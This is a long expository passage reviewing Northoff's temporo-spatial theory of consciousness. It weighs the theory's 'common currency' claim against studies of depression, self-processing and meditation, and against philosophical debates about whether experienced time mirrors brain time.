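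The temporo-spatial theory does rule out some results. People should not have rich experiences while slow and fast activity are completely uncoupled. An awake person with a long and widespread posterior response should have an experience even before lateral frontal cortex becomes active. The prior state should change what people experience, so evidence that it changes only their readiness to say "seen" would seriously undermine the theory. Each of these results would count against the theory only if its supporters had agreed beforehand on how to measure uncoupling, expansion or experience.

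Biyu He, who worked on several of the experiments behind expansion, doubts that any single account will cover all kinds of awareness. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* argues that even within vision, the brain regions involved, the timing and the flow of information vary with circumstances. This is a problem for Northoff and Huang's theory, which places experience at the back of the brain in the first 300 milliseconds and access at the front afterwards. They could drop the fixed places and times and define expansion only by comparison with an unconscious response to the same stimulus, but they would then lose their main reason for treating late frontal activity as access rather than experience.

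### Comparisons with rival theories

Researchers often leave out the temporo-spatial theory when they compare the leading theories. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) discuss a 2022 debate at the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. The debate's organisers chose the workspace theory, integrated information theory, higher-order theory and recurrent processing theory, and also planned to include predictive processing. Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious when the person represents themselves as being in it. Recurrent processing theorists, including Lamme, link experience to feedback between sensory areas.

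Broader surveys include the theory. Closer to Truth's *Northoff’s Temporo-Spatial Sentience* lists it in a catalogue of theories of consciousness, and *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* compares it with four rivals and favours it for nesting the contents of experience within a longer span of time. Both works compare ideas without any new experiment.

The Cogitate experiment and its follow-up in animals compared the workspace theory with integrated information theory, but neither tested the temporo-spatial theory. The experiment with matched trials would be a suitable way to test the temporo-spatial theory against integrated information theory. As in Cogitate, supporters of both theories would have to commit themselves in advance. They would need to specify which features of brain activity must match, how closely, and what result would count as failure.

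## Features shared by brain activity and experience

Northoff's "common currency" claim is that brain activity and experience share temporal and spatial features, as the groove of a vinyl record and the music it produces share a rhythm. This is a stronger claim than that brain activity and experience vary together. Heavier cars tend to use more fuel, for example, but weight and fuel consumption are different quantities. Most of the evidence so far seems to show only that brain activity and experience vary together.

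### From a missing link to a theory

In 2017 Northoff and Huang described the brain's own temporal and spatial features as a "missing link" between a stimulus and the experience of it. In *Lessons From Astronomy and Biology for the Mind* (2019), Northoff widened the claim from stimuli to mental life in general, describing these features as the "missing ingredient" that connects the brain with consciousness and the self. He pointed out that William James and Edmund Husserl had already described consciousness in terms of time, James as a stream and Husserl as a present that includes what has just happened and what is about to happen.

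In 2020, Northoff, Soren Wainio-Theberge and the philosopher Kathinka Evers made this an explicit hypothesis about brain and mind. They proposed that the range of configurations that spontaneous brain activity passes through corresponds to consciousness, its integration over time to the self, and its speed to how fast time seems to pass. They described the relation as non-causal, so brain activity would not produce experience the way a match produces a flame.

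Northoff's 2024 book still has a chapter on the "common currency hypothesis". Later that year, Northoff, Buccellato and Zilio gave a first outline of a "common currency theory" in *Connecting brain and mind through temporo-spatial dynamics* (2024; in print 2025). They added examples from thought, meditation, depression and attention, and cited depression and meditation to argue that brain and mind share spatial as well as temporal features.

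Northoff's "common currency" is a set of features that brain activity and experience share. Decision neuroscientists use the same term for a single scale of value. They propose that the brain compares unlike goods, such as an apple and a coffee, by putting both on this scale. Unlike Northoff's currency, the scale lies entirely within brain activity and allows one good to be traded off against another.

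### What the two sides might share

Northoff and his colleagues discuss five main features. The table pairs each one with its nearest counterpart in experience.

| Feature | In the brain | In experience |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How often activity rises and falls | How often thoughts change direction |
| Duration | How long activity stays similar to itself | How long a thought or focus lasts |
| Variability | How much activity changes over time | How much the focus of thought changes |
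| Scale-free structure | A power law across slow and fast activity | Continuity of the self over short and long periods |
| Spatial layout | How activity is spread between core and sensory regions | The balance between oneself and the surroundings |

The first three rows allow a direct comparison because both thoughts and brain activity can be measured in seconds or cycles per second. The fourth would allow one too if researchers calculated a power-law exponent from a long record of someone's experience. "Continuity of the self" is a much looser counterpart, since a person can feel like the same person from year to year without anything in their experience following a power law.

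The fifth row is the most doubtful because it pairs a change of place, the shift of activity from sensory cortex to midline regions, with a change in what a person thinks about, such as a shift of attention from the street to their own worries. Both shifts are "inward" only figuratively. In *Project for a Spatiotemporal Neuroscience*, Northoff and Scalabrini (2021) take the idea of a mental layout from Sigmund Freud, who divided the psyche into systems such as the conscious and the unconscious. But they open the paper with a passage in which Freud writes that this layout has, for the present, nothing to do with anatomy.

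Northoff and Scalabrini also give the clearest argument for expecting shared features. They say that neuroscientists usually describe the brain as a set of fixed functions in fixed places, whereas psychoanalysts describe the psyche as changing and organised. Because these descriptions are so different, any connection between brain and psyche looks accidental, a problem they call the "gap of contingency". They therefore describe the brain in the same terms as the psyche and postulate that the two "must share some features". But if researchers choose a description of the brain because it resembles their description of the psyche, some of the resemblance comes from that choice. To test the claim, they have to measure a feature separately in the brain and in the psyche, in a way that could reveal a mismatch.

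Northoff, Buccellato and Zilio place the correspondences between brain and mind on a continuum from simple to complex. Existing research suggests possible examples. At the simple end, a single feature would have the same value in the brain and in experience, for instance if a brain network and a person's attention both swung back and forth every 20 seconds. Further along, the values could differ but change in the same direction, as they would if brain activity and thought both slowed down in depression. In a complex case, a relation between brain measurements would correspond to a relation within experience. In research on meditation, for example, the difference between a person's neural timescales in two tasks is related to how sharply they feel separate from the world.

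Complex correspondences between brain activity and experience are easier to find by chance than simple ones. Five features of brain activity and five of experience make 25 possible pairs. If none were related, researchers testing every pair at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still expect one or two to appear related. If they also test differences between tasks and changes over time, the number of pairs rises quickly.

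### The swing between inner and outer awareness

In *Two Distinct Neuronal Networks Mediate the Awareness of Environment and of Self*, Vanhaudenhuyse, Demertzi and colleagues (2010) report the best candidate for a simple correspondence between brain activity and experience. They asked 31 people at rest to rate, at each beep, how aware they were of their surroundings and of their own thoughts. When one rating was high, the other tended to be low, and awareness swung from one to the other and back about every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz). In an fMRI experiment with 22 people, stronger inner awareness went with more activity in midline regions, and stronger outer awareness went with more activity in lateral frontal and parietal regions.

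The brain networks involved also fluctuate at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 Hz. The same quantity, cycles per second, applies to both brain activity and people's reports of their experience, which is the kind of evidence the idea of a common currency requires.

But the 20-second figure may be largely due to the method. Rostami, Borjali and colleagues (2022), in *Slow and Powerless Thought Dynamic Relates to Brooding*, based their experiment on this procedure. Their beeps came 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 seconds apart, averaging 20 seconds, so someone whose awareness swung every 20 seconds would give only about one rating per swing. Uneven gaps help an analysis detect such fast rhythms, but because these gaps are all multiples of five seconds, the ratings can't distinguish rhythms above 0.1 Hz from slower ones.

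If the ratings contained no rhythm and the analysis picked a frequency at random between 0 and 0.1 Hz for each person, the average would be 0.05 Hz, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Rostami and colleagues give the earlier result as 0.05 ± 0.03 Hz and report 0.06 ± 0.03 Hz for their own healthy participants, both close to what chance would produce.

The swing may still be real, because Rostami and colleagues found a slower rhythm in one group of patients, and random picks would not normally separate two groups. But researchers should run the same analysis on each person's ratings in shuffled order before they match the 20-second swing to brain activity. The fMRI data have a similar weakness. fMRI also misses faster rhythms, and if researchers can observe both signals only below 0.1 Hz, both will appear to fluctuate in that range.

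### Slow thoughts in depression

Rostami and colleagues studied whether this swing is slower in depression. They tested 30 healthy people, 24 with major depression and 30 with bipolar disorder who were depressed at the time. At each beep, participants rated their inner and outer awareness from 1 to 4. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other and looked for the strongest rhythm in the difference.

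In major depression, that rhythm averaged 0.04 Hz (one cycle every 25 seconds), compared with 0.06 Hz (one every 17 seconds or so) in healthy people. Its speed did not differ between the bipolar and healthy groups. The rhythm had less power in both patient groups than in healthy people. Lower power correlated with more severe symptoms on a depression questionnaire (r = −0.61 in major depression and −0.57 in bipolar disorder). It also correlated with more brooding, or passive dwelling on one's problems, in major depression (r = −0.58) but not in bipolar disorder.

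Rostami and colleagues suggest that low power may be related to the lack of mental energy that depressed people often report. This connection sounds more natural than it is because of the word "power", which here refers to how far the ratings swing. If one person's difference score alternates between +3 and −3 and another's alternates between +1 and −1 at the same speed, the first has nine times the power. A depressed person who is absorbed in their worries at nearly every beep will therefore show low power whether or not their thoughts feel weak. Power had a moderate negative correlation with the questionnaire item on loss of energy (r = −0.40). All the patients were taking medication, which could affect both their thinking and their ratings.

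The study's main limitation as evidence for the common currency is that the researchers did not record brain activity, so their results are only about experience. They say future work must establish whether the relevant brain networks also alternate more slowly and with less power in depression.

*Disrupted Spatiotemporal Complexity of Resting-State Electroencephalogram Dynamics* measured both brain activity and experience, using resting EEG and a rumination questionnaire. In people with major depression, more depressive rumination was correlated with stronger cross-frequency coupling over the left parietal cortex, with correlations of about 0.48 to 0.59 at the electrodes that passed the statistical test. Rumination was not correlated with the power or complexity of the signal. Even a large correlation does not show that brain activity and experience share a feature, because the coupling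 is a relation between fast and slow brain rhythms, while the questionnaire score reflects how often someone dwells on their sadness. To show a shared feature, the study would have had to measure a property of the ruminating thoughts themselves, such as their pace or repetition.

The spatial half of the claim rests on work such as *Shift to the core* (Scalabrini, Palladini and colleagues, 2026), which reports an abnormal balance between core and peripheral brain regions in unipolar and bipolar depression. This finding fits with patients' thoughts turning inward, but it fits equally well with the ordinary idea that core regions are involved in thinking about oneself.

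Researchers can also study the pace of thought without assuming a common currency. *Facilitating Thought Progression*, a framework from outside Northoff's group, treats depression as a disorder of how thoughts progress, and describes that progression by its breadth, speed, flexibility, novelty and scope. Some of these features concern meaning, such as how far apart successive ideas are, and have no obvious counterpart in the timing of brain activity.

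### The self over short delays

In *Temporal integration as "common currency" of brain and self* (2020), Kolvoort, Wainio-Theberge and colleagues compared brain activity with behaviour. They recorded EEG from 31 people, with an average age of 20, who looked at a cross for seven minutes. The participants then learned to associate three shapes with the labels "you", "friend" and "stranger". On each trial they saw a shape and a label and judged whether they matched. The label appeared either with the shape or after a gap of 40, 120 or 700 milliseconds.

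People usually do better with the shape that stands for themselves. Kolvoort and colleagues calculated this advantage in accuracy for each gap and fitted a straight line through each person's four values. An upward slope meant that the advantage grew with longer gaps. They then correlated the slopes with two measures of the resting EEG:

| EEG measure | Correlation with the slope |
|---|---|
| Power-law exponent | 0.39 |
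| Power-law exponent without oscillations | 0.34 |
| Autocorrelation window | 0.27 |

The exponent accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in people's ranks on the slope, and the window for about 7 per cent. After the researchers controlled for working memory, only the correlation between the exponent and the slope stayed significant. They found no such correlations for reaction times.

Kolvoort and colleagues interpret both sides as "temporal integration", meaning that brain activity remains related to itself over time and that a person connects a shape with a label that comes later. But the window averaged only 36 milliseconds, and the longest gap between shape and label was about 19 times as long. The brain measure and the task therefore don't share a duration, and the exponent has no counterpart in the task.

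The slope is also an odd measure of integration, because a downward slope could mean better integration. Participants became more accurate overall as the gap grew. Suppose someone's accuracy rises from 90 to 96 per cent for their own shape and from 80 to 94 per cent for the others. They have become better at connecting all the shapes with their labels, but their advantage for the self has shrunk from 10 points to 2. In the experiment, 17 people had a downward slope and 14 an upward one, and the group's overall advantage in accuracy did not change reliably with the gap.

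The location of the effect is also uncertain. As the researchers had predicted, the correlations were fairly high in two midline regions associated with the self (0.43 to 0.48). But the highest correlation for the exponent (0.55) was in the somatosensory cortex, which they had included for comparison. They sensibly avoid strong conclusions about regions.

Participants did not have to describe how they experience themselves for any of this. Earlier studies by Huang and colleagues with fMRI and by Annemarie Wolff and colleagues with EEG came a little closer to this by relating the exponent to questionnaires about self-consciousness. Northoff and Horvat (2022) are interested in something more basic, a sense of continuing through time that is present even when people are not reflecting on themselves. Faster learning of a label and a tendency to think about oneself do not measure that sense.

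### Meditation

Some experienced meditators report "non-dual" states, in which the boundary between themselves and the world dissolves. Saketh, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, looked for a counterpart to these states in brain activity. They recorded EEG from advanced meditators in the Isha Yoga tradition, novices and non-meditators. Participants watched their breath with their eyes closed, which directs attention inward, and did a visual task with their eyes open, which directs it outward.

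Novices and non-meditators had longer autocorrelation windows while watching their breath than during the visual task. In the 31 advanced meditators, the difference was not significant, mainly because their windows were shorter than other people's while they watched their breath. A second set of recordings, from 43 expert meditators, also showed no difference between the tasks. Among the 53 people with data on both measures, those with a smaller difference between tasks tended to score higher on questions about non-duality, answered just after watching their breath (a correlation of −0.31).

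Closing the eyes strengthens alpha activity, which could distort a comparison between closed and open eyes. When Saketh and colleagues controlled for alpha power, the difference between the groups remained, but was barely significant (p = 0.045). Their correlation is less secure because advanced meditators had both smaller differences between closed and open eyes and higher scores. Pooling them with beginners could therefore produce a correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each group. Among the 19 advanced meditators alone, the correlation was −0.40 but not significant, and with so few people the true value could be anywhere from strongly negative to slightly positive.

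The researchers suggest that brain and experience may share the duration of neural timescales. But the two sides have only a lack of difference in common, which in the brain is between two recordings made during different tasks and in experience is between the self and the world at a single moment. Two things can have the same duration without being experienced as one, as with two films of the same length. The result may be a useful marker of non-dual states, but the participants' questionnaires did not measure duration.

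Other studies also find that brain activity becomes less persistent during meditation. *Controlling the Temporal Structure of Brain Oscillations by Focused Attention Meditation* reports that experienced meditators had weaker long-range temporal correlations while meditating than while resting with their eyes closed. In the larger of its two datasets, this weakening was related to how absorbed people felt. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, an MEG study, found the same trend in two Buddhist practices. However, Saketh and colleagues cite work in which timescales were longer during meditation with a broad focus and shorter during mantra repetition.

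Long-range correlations weaken in fMRI recordings of deep sleep, and they also weaken in meditators who feel deeply absorbed but are still conscious. The same kind of change in the brain can therefore accompany very different experiences, at least when researchers compare different instruments and frequency ranges.

Group comparisons also cannot easily distinguish a passing state from a lasting trait. In *Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness*, Ihalainen, Oswald and colleagues (2026) review reports of lasting change in meditators. They distinguish the contents of experience from its structure, which includes how experience is framed in time. A common currency should operate at the level of structure. They conclude, however, that current methods have a limited ability to detect lasting change.

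### Attention and wandering thoughts

In the same recordings, with all groups combined, Saketh and colleagues found clearly longer neural timescales when attention was directed inward than outward. But they relied only on the instructions and did not measure where people's attention actually was. For brain activity and experience to share a duration, episodes of inward attention would also have to last longer. Rostami and colleagues measured such episodes and found that they lasted longer in depressed people, but the episodes last for seconds, whereas EEG timescales are usually a small fraction of a second.

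*Alpha and theta peak frequency track on- and off-thoughts* (2022) relates brain rhythms to the number of thoughts a person has in mind. People who were focused on a task tended to have a single thought, and people whose minds had wandered tended to have several. The peak frequencies of alpha and theta activity shifted in opposite directions in the two states, while the power of these rhythms did not track the states. The paper presents this as a possible common currency. However, an alpha rhythm of 10 Hz does not mean ten thoughts a second, and the number of thoughts in mind at once does not measure their speed.

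*Distinct timescales dissociate spontaneous thought dimensions* (2025) separates two aspects of thought that researchers often merge. It associates fast tapping with thoughts about the task and slow tapping with thoughts that turn inward, and suggests that slow timing leaves more room for memory. On this account, timescales help support different kinds of thought, but the thoughts themselves need not be fast or slow.

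The table sorts the main cases by what researchers measured.

| Case | Brain measure | Mental measure | Type of mental measure | Same quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer awareness (Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues) | Frequency of slow fluctuations | Frequency of swings in ratings | Experience | Yes, but not matched person by person |
| Thoughts in depression (Rostami and colleagues) | None | Frequency and power of swings in ratings | Experience and questionnaires | No brain measure |
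| The self over delays (Kolvoort and colleagues) | Exponent and autocorrelation window | Change in accuracy | Behaviour | No |
| Non-duality (Saketh and colleagues) | Difference between two windows | Non-duality score | Questionnaire about experience | No |
| On- and off-thoughts | Peak frequency of alpha and theta | Number of thoughts | Experience | No |

### Combining brain recordings with trained reports

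Better evidence will require better records of experience. In 2025, Northoff and Bianca Ventura proposed combining measures of brain dynamics with reports from people trained to observe their own experience. The idea of using such reports comes from the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, who called his programme neurophenomenology. He wanted careful descriptions of experience to guide the analysis of brain recordings and show researchers which moments to compare. *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation* (Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers have since applied the programme to meditation.

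*Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025) is a case study of one meditator with more than 20,000 hours of practice. The meditator went through a series of deep absorption states in 29 sessions, rating the experience while researchers recorded EEG. Studying one person repeatedly avoids comparing meditators with people who differ from them in many other ways. But an expert may have learned to expect a particular sequence of experiences, and may rate them accordingly.

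*The Default Mode Network and inner time consciousness* (Northoff, Buccellato and Ventura, 2025), a review, compares findings about that network with reports of how people experience time and self in anaesthesia, meditation, depression and mania. The review covers many more states, but the brain data and the reports often come from different studies, so it can show only that the two change in compatible ways.

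Researchers could test the common currency directly by asking participants to move a slider continuously for half an hour to show how far their attention is turned inward, while recording their infraslow brain activity. They could then calculate the same quantities from both signals, such as the main frequency and the power-law exponent, and check whether each person's slider record matches their own brain activity better than it matches someone else's. They would also need to exclude brain activity related to moving the hand, since it is bound to share the movement's timing.

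### Operational architectonics

Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts had worked on a similar idea for decades before Northoff and his colleagues published their hypothesis. Fingelkurts, Fingelkurts and Neves (2020) summarise their theory, operational architectonics, in *From spatio-temporal brain-mind dynamics to Spatiotemporal Neuroscience*, a comment on that hypothesis. In this theory, brain and mind share "operations", processes that last for some time and can combine into more complex ones.

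According to the theory, a group of neurons that briefly works together produces a local electric field, which corresponds to a simple element of experience, such as a colour. When several of these fields synchronise, they form an "operational module", which corresponds to something more complex, such as an object or a thought. Someone who sees a red ball rolling past would have local fields for the colour, the shape and the movement, and the ball would appear as one object when those fields synchronise. Modules can also combine, so simpler operations are nested inside more complex ones.

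Fingelkurts and colleagues distinguish three levels of space and time: the brain's physical space and time, the structure of its electric fields (best recorded with EEG), and the space and time of experience. They hold that the last two have the same structure and correspond one to one. In their view, experience can't be separated from the structure of the fields, although it can be separated from the underlying anatomy.

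The Fingelkurtses' claim of one-to-one correspondence is much stronger than Northoff's claim of a continuum. It means that different structures of operations can never go with the same experience, and that an experience can never change while the structure stays the same. A single clear exception would refute it. Unlike theirs, Northoff's theory can accommodate a weak correlation between a timescale and a questionnaire by treating it as a complex correspondence.

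Operations in experience are hard to count. Seeing a red ball might involve one operation, three or a dozen. If researchers use the EEG to decide, the operations in experience will match those in the brain by definition. To avoid this, they would need to identify the operations from people's reports before comparing them with the electric fields. "Operation" may also be too general a term to link brain and mind in particular, because a washing machine also performs operations that last for some time and combine into longer programmes.

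Fingelkurts and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Walter Freeman as a major influence. Freeman described cortical activity as a series of brief spatial patterns, like the frames of a film. They welcome Northoff's proposal as part of the same effort. But if Northoff and Zilio are right to object to the separate frames of integrated information theory, their objection also applies to Freeman's model, unless nesting short operations within longer ones provides the missing continuity.

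### Other comments on the 2020 hypothesis

The neuroscientist Karl Friston approached the hypothesis from physics. In *Dynamics versus dualism* (2020), he writes that it sounds "perfectly tenable" to someone who thinks of living things in terms of Langevin dynamics. A Langevin equation describes how a system's state x changes through a combination of regular and random influences:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

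Here f(x) is the tendency that pulls the system towards the states it usually occupies, and ω stands for random disturbances. Friston might find a common currency plausible because, in his wider work, he holds that a brain's internal states can be described both as physical states with certain probabilities and as encoding beliefs about the outside world. On this view, a change in the brain changes both descriptions.

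This makes it clearer what brain and mind could share, because one process has two descriptions. But Langevin equations also describe a speck of dust jittering in water, so to support the common currency, Friston would need to say which systems have a mental description and why. Encoding beliefs is also not obviously the same as having experiences.

Atasoy, Deco and Kringelbach (2019), in *Harmonic waves as the fundamental principle underlying temporo-spatial dynamics*, propose a more specific basis for the shared dynamics. A guitar string can vibrate as a whole, in halves, in thirds and so on, and any sound it makes is a mixture of these patterns. Researchers can calculate similar patterns for the brain from a matrix L that represents its wiring:

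Lψ_k = λ_k ψ_k

Each ψ_k is a pattern of activity across the cortex. The larger its λ_k, the more abruptly the pattern changes from one connected region to the next. Brain activity at time t is a weighted sum of the patterns, Σ a_k(t)ψ_k. The patterns describe the layout of the activity and the weights a_k(t) describe how it changes over time, so a single formula covers both space and time. That would be an improvement on lists of loosely related measures, but only for describing brain activity. To calculate a matching set of patterns for an experience, someone would first have to decide what its parts are.

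Several of the same researchers raised the question of scale in Vila-Vidal, Capouskova and colleagues (2019), *Uncovering the spatiotemporal scales of common neuro-mental constructs*. The question matters because the evidence ranges from windows of 36 milliseconds to swings of 20 seconds. If Northoff and his colleagues don't specify which timescale in the brain corresponds to which timescale in experience, they can nearly always find some brain measure that fits.

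*An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* (2024), written from a phenomenological point of view, raises a more basic objection, that the contents of experience disappear from Northoff's account. It agrees with him that consciousness has a structure in time and space and that researchers should pay more attention to spontaneous brain activity. But the smell of coffee and the sound of a cello could begin together, last equally long and fade at the same rate, and still be entirely different experiences. Northoff could answer that the brain activity behind them differs in its spatial layout, since smell and hearing involve different regions. However, neither experience is laid out like those regions, so in this case the spatial difference in the brain would correlate with the difference in experience without being a feature that brain and experience share.

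## Brain time and experienced time

Of the features that brain activity and experience might share, duration looks the most promising, because a clock can time both. Northoff and Huang already relied on it in 2017, when they first wrote of a "common currency". They started from the lingering last notes of a melody, and from the opera-goer who still sees the last scene after it is over. Their argument runs as follows:

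1. A stimulus lasts longer in experience than it does physically.
2. When people consciously perceive a stimulus, the brain's response also outlasts the stimulus.
3. The brain's longer activity therefore supplies the extra duration in experience.

Northoff and Huang offer the conclusion tentatively. It depends on a premise they don't state, that experience inherits its temporal properties from the brain activity underlying it. Without that premise, a long response might be necessary for any experience, however long the stimulus seems to last. Similarly, a photograph of a lightning flash may take an hour to develop without making the flash look an hour long.

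The starting point is also ambiguous. Someone who "still hears" the last note may have the impression that it is still sounding, or may hear that it has just ended and remain aware of it as past. The note seems longer than it was only in the first case. The second case describes ordinary listening better, because if every note seemed to go on sounding for a few seconds, a melody would become a blur of overlapping notes.

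The hidden premise looks doubtful given Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a very brief patch produced a response lasting seconds. If the experience lasted as long as the response, participants should have seen the patch for seconds. The researchers didn't ask how long it seemed to last, but presumably people saw a brief flash.

How long a note seems to last is also a matter of time perception, which Northoff and Huang set aside, so their argument needs a link they don't supply.

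### The time of representing and the time represented

Dennett and Kinsbourne, a philosopher and a neurologist, argued in 1992 that the brain does not have to use time to represent time. Their example is the spoken phrase "a bright, brief flash of red light". It takes a second or two to say, far longer than the flash it describes, and its opening words do not stand for the start of the flash. The time of representing (how long the phrase takes) can therefore differ from the time represented (how long the flash lasts).

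Signals can also arrive in a different order from the events they represent. In January 1815, British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans 15 days after negotiators in Belgium had signed a truce. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a commander in Calcutta who hears of the battle five days before he hears of the truce. He can tell from the dates on the letters that the truce came first. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt that the brain attaches dates to its signals, but they think it can work out the order of events by comparing the contents of different signals, much as a film editor slides a soundtrack along until it fits the pictures.

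They accept that the timing of brain activity matters in two ways. The visual system has to register which position came first to tell whether a spot is moving left or right, and a signal must arrive in time to guide behaviour. But once the brain has worked out "left to right", it can pass on that result at any convenient time.

In the 2017 argument, the duration of the brain's response is a time of representing, and the apparent duration of the note is a time represented. A two-second response could represent a note of 50 milliseconds. The two durations may in fact match, but Northoff and Huang can't assume that they do.

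### Colour phi and the cutaneous rabbit

Dennett and Kinsbourne's best-known example is colour phi. Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau (1976) briefly showed people a red spot and then a green one in a different place, with 200 milliseconds between the onsets. People reported seeing a single spot move and change from red to green about halfway across. Yet the brain has no information about the green spot's position or colour until that spot appears.

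The colour phi effect may be less clear-cut than its fame suggests. The vision scientist Bach, in *Colour Phi Phenomenon*, says he is quite uncertain what he sees. Kolers and von Grünau had people use a pointer afterwards to mark where the colour changed, which could make a vague impression seem more definite.

The cutaneous rabbit, an illusion of touch, raises the same puzzle. *The Temporal Structure of Experience* (Phillips, 2014) describes a version in which a device delivers 15 taps of 2 milliseconds each: five at the wrist, five 10 centimetres further up the arm and five 10 centimetres above that. The illusion works best with gaps of 40 to 60 milliseconds between taps. People feel the taps hop up the arm in roughly equal steps, with the second tap slightly above the wrist. If the taps stop after the first five, people feel all five at the wrist. The sixth tap therefore affects where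 people feel the second, even though it comes four gaps, or about 160 to 240 milliseconds, later.

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two explanations. In the "Stalinesque" one, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain waits for the later stimulus and edits the sequence before producing the experience. In the "Orwellian" one, people first experience a red spot and a green spot without movement, and the brain then rewrites their memory. Both predict the same reports. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that at such short intervals there is no fact about which is right, because no place in the brain marks the moment when a content becomes conscious.

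These illusions count against a simple version of the hidden premise. In *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, Arstila explains why for apparent motion in general. The brain has to process the second flash before it can construct the movement towards it. If people experienced each event as soon as the brain finished processing it, they should see the second flash before the movement, but they report seeing the movement first.

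A more careful version of the claim survives, on which the brain would edit the sequence first and then run through the result in the order that people report. The activity underlying the experience would then have the same timing as the experience, and only the earlier, unconscious processing would differ. To use this defence, Northoff and Huang would have to say which part of the brain's response underlies the experience and which part prepares it, because a measurement of the whole response doesn't separate them.

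### Changes over several hundred milliseconds

Researchers call such effects postdictive, because a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. The philosopher Michel (2020) notes that many of them operate over 100 to 150 milliseconds and doesn't find this revolutionary. Visual signals take 50 or 60 milliseconds just to travel from the eye to the visual cortex, so some unconscious processing before an experience is to be expected.

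Other effects last longer. In a 2019 experiment, Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog showed people streams of short lines spreading outwards from a centre. When one line had a small sideways break in it, the other lines in its stream seemed to have the break too. When a later line had a break in the opposite direction, the two breaks tended to cancel, and people could not report them separately. The breaks combined over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the person.

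*All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020) reviews such results and proposes that perception has two stages. The brain first processes stimuli continuously and unconsciously for a substantial time, and a conscious percept then occurs at a single moment. A review in *Inference* (2022) of their paper puts the delay between an event and the percept at up to half a second.

If this model is right, most of a long brain response occurs before any experience does. The experience would then present duration as a feature of the stimulus, like its colour, and a long response would no longer correspond to a long experience. The evidence does not require this conclusion, because people may briefly experience the first break and then lose all memory of it.

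The timing is still a problem for the theory, which places the experience of a content between about 100 and 300 milliseconds. If a line shown at 450 milliseconds can still change what people see, the brain has not settled the content by 300. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use these effects to argue against theories on which people are conscious of a feature once sensory areas represent and process it well enough. Northoff and Huang's theory is not purely local, since it also requires the response to spread. But if they let expansion last until half a second, it overlaps with globalisation.

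### Does experience have the timing of what it presents?

Phillips thinks Dennett's analogies prove much less than people suppose. Experiences occur in time but have no colour, so the fact that an experience of a green tree isn't green doesn't show that an experience of a long note needn't be long. When a traffic light changes from amber to red, people can easily say which experience came first. Letters and paintings are poor comparisons because they don't unfold in time as experience does. Film does, and within a scene it normally takes two seconds to show a two-second event.

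Phillips therefore defends what he calls the naive view, that an experience has the temporal structure that its objects appear to have. If someone experiences an event as lasting two seconds, the experience itself must last two seconds. This seems to conflict with the cutaneous rabbit, which seems to require either a delay or a rewritten memory. Phillips answers that the basic units of experience are stretches of about half a second, and that what someone feels at the instant of the second tap depends on the whole stretch containing that instant. The stretch is an experience of taps at the wrist if there are five taps, and of taps moving up the arm if there are 15. On this account, there is no earlier, accurate experience of the second tap that has to be revised.

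Builes and Impagnatiello object in *Experience and Time* that if experiences with duration were basic, what people experience would depend implausibly on the future. In the rabbit illusion, what someone feels at the second tap would depend on taps that have not yet come. Phillips can accept this because, on his view, facts about instants are not basic, but many people will be reluctant to accept it just to avoid a delay.

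Others deny that the naive view is the only coherent one. *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* argues that it is coherent for an experience to differ in duration from what it presents, and that Phillips's appeal to introspection fails. Geoffrey Lee goes further in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014). He grants that it is introspectively plausible that experience mirrors the timing of apparent events, but argues that facts about how the brain represents time count against this. On his view, an experience of change has no temporal structure of its own.

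Phillips also mentions a challenge from Sebastian Watzl (2013), based on an illusion called motion silencing. Dots arranged in a ring keep changing colour, but they seem to stop changing when the ring starts to rotate. A viewer who still sees each dot's current colour must have a changing experience, although nothing seems to change colour. If that description is right, the experience has a temporal feature that its apparent objects lack. A defender of the naive view could reply that viewers don't track each dot's colour that closely.

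### The view the theory needs

Even if Phillips is right that a stimulus seems to last as long as the experience of it, Northoff and Huang's conclusion doesn't follow. It also requires the experience to last as long as the brain activity, which Phillips doesn't argue for. Arstila points out that the naive view is neutral about neural processing, and distinguishes it from "temporal isomorphism", the thesis that the apparent timing of events matches the timing of the brain processes underlying the experience. The 2017 argument depends on temporal isomorphism, applied to duration.

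Northoff and Huang allow that the correspondence they propose between brain and experience might be an identity. If an experience is a certain brain process, the two must last equally long. But a two-second process could still be an experience of a brief flash, so the identity would not show that an experience lasts as long as its object appears to last.

In 1890, William James considered a very similar idea: that the outer world stamps its succession on the brain, and the mental stream copies the brain's changes exactly. As Phillips recounts, James found this natural but "unfortunately too crude", because having feelings one after another does not by itself amount to feeling succession. By the same reasoning, an experience that lasts for some time is not necessarily an experience of something lasting.

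Researchers could test temporal isomorphism by showing people the same 50-millisecond patch many times and having them compare its duration with that of a reference patch. If the thesis holds for duration, the patch should seem longer on trials when the brain's response lasts longer. They would also have to vary how long people wait before answering, since holding the patch in memory could prolong the response without making the patch seem longer.

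### Cycles of minutes and moments of seconds

The mismatch is larger for infraslow activity, which is central to the theory. James and others use the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time that a person seems to experience as present. It must have some length if people hear one note follow another rather than infer it afterwards. Dresp-Langley (2022), in *Consciousness beyond neural fields*, estimates that single conscious states last no more than a few hundred milliseconds, and the philosopher Barry Dainton estimates that the specious present lasts about half a second. A common upper estimate is three seconds, which is also where Northoff and Zilio separate the linking of contents from the longer stream of consciousness.

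| Event or process | Duration |
|---|---|
| Conscious state (Dresp-Langley) | A few tenths of a second |
| Specious present (Dainton) | About 0.5 seconds |
| Experienced moment, common upper figure | About 3 seconds |
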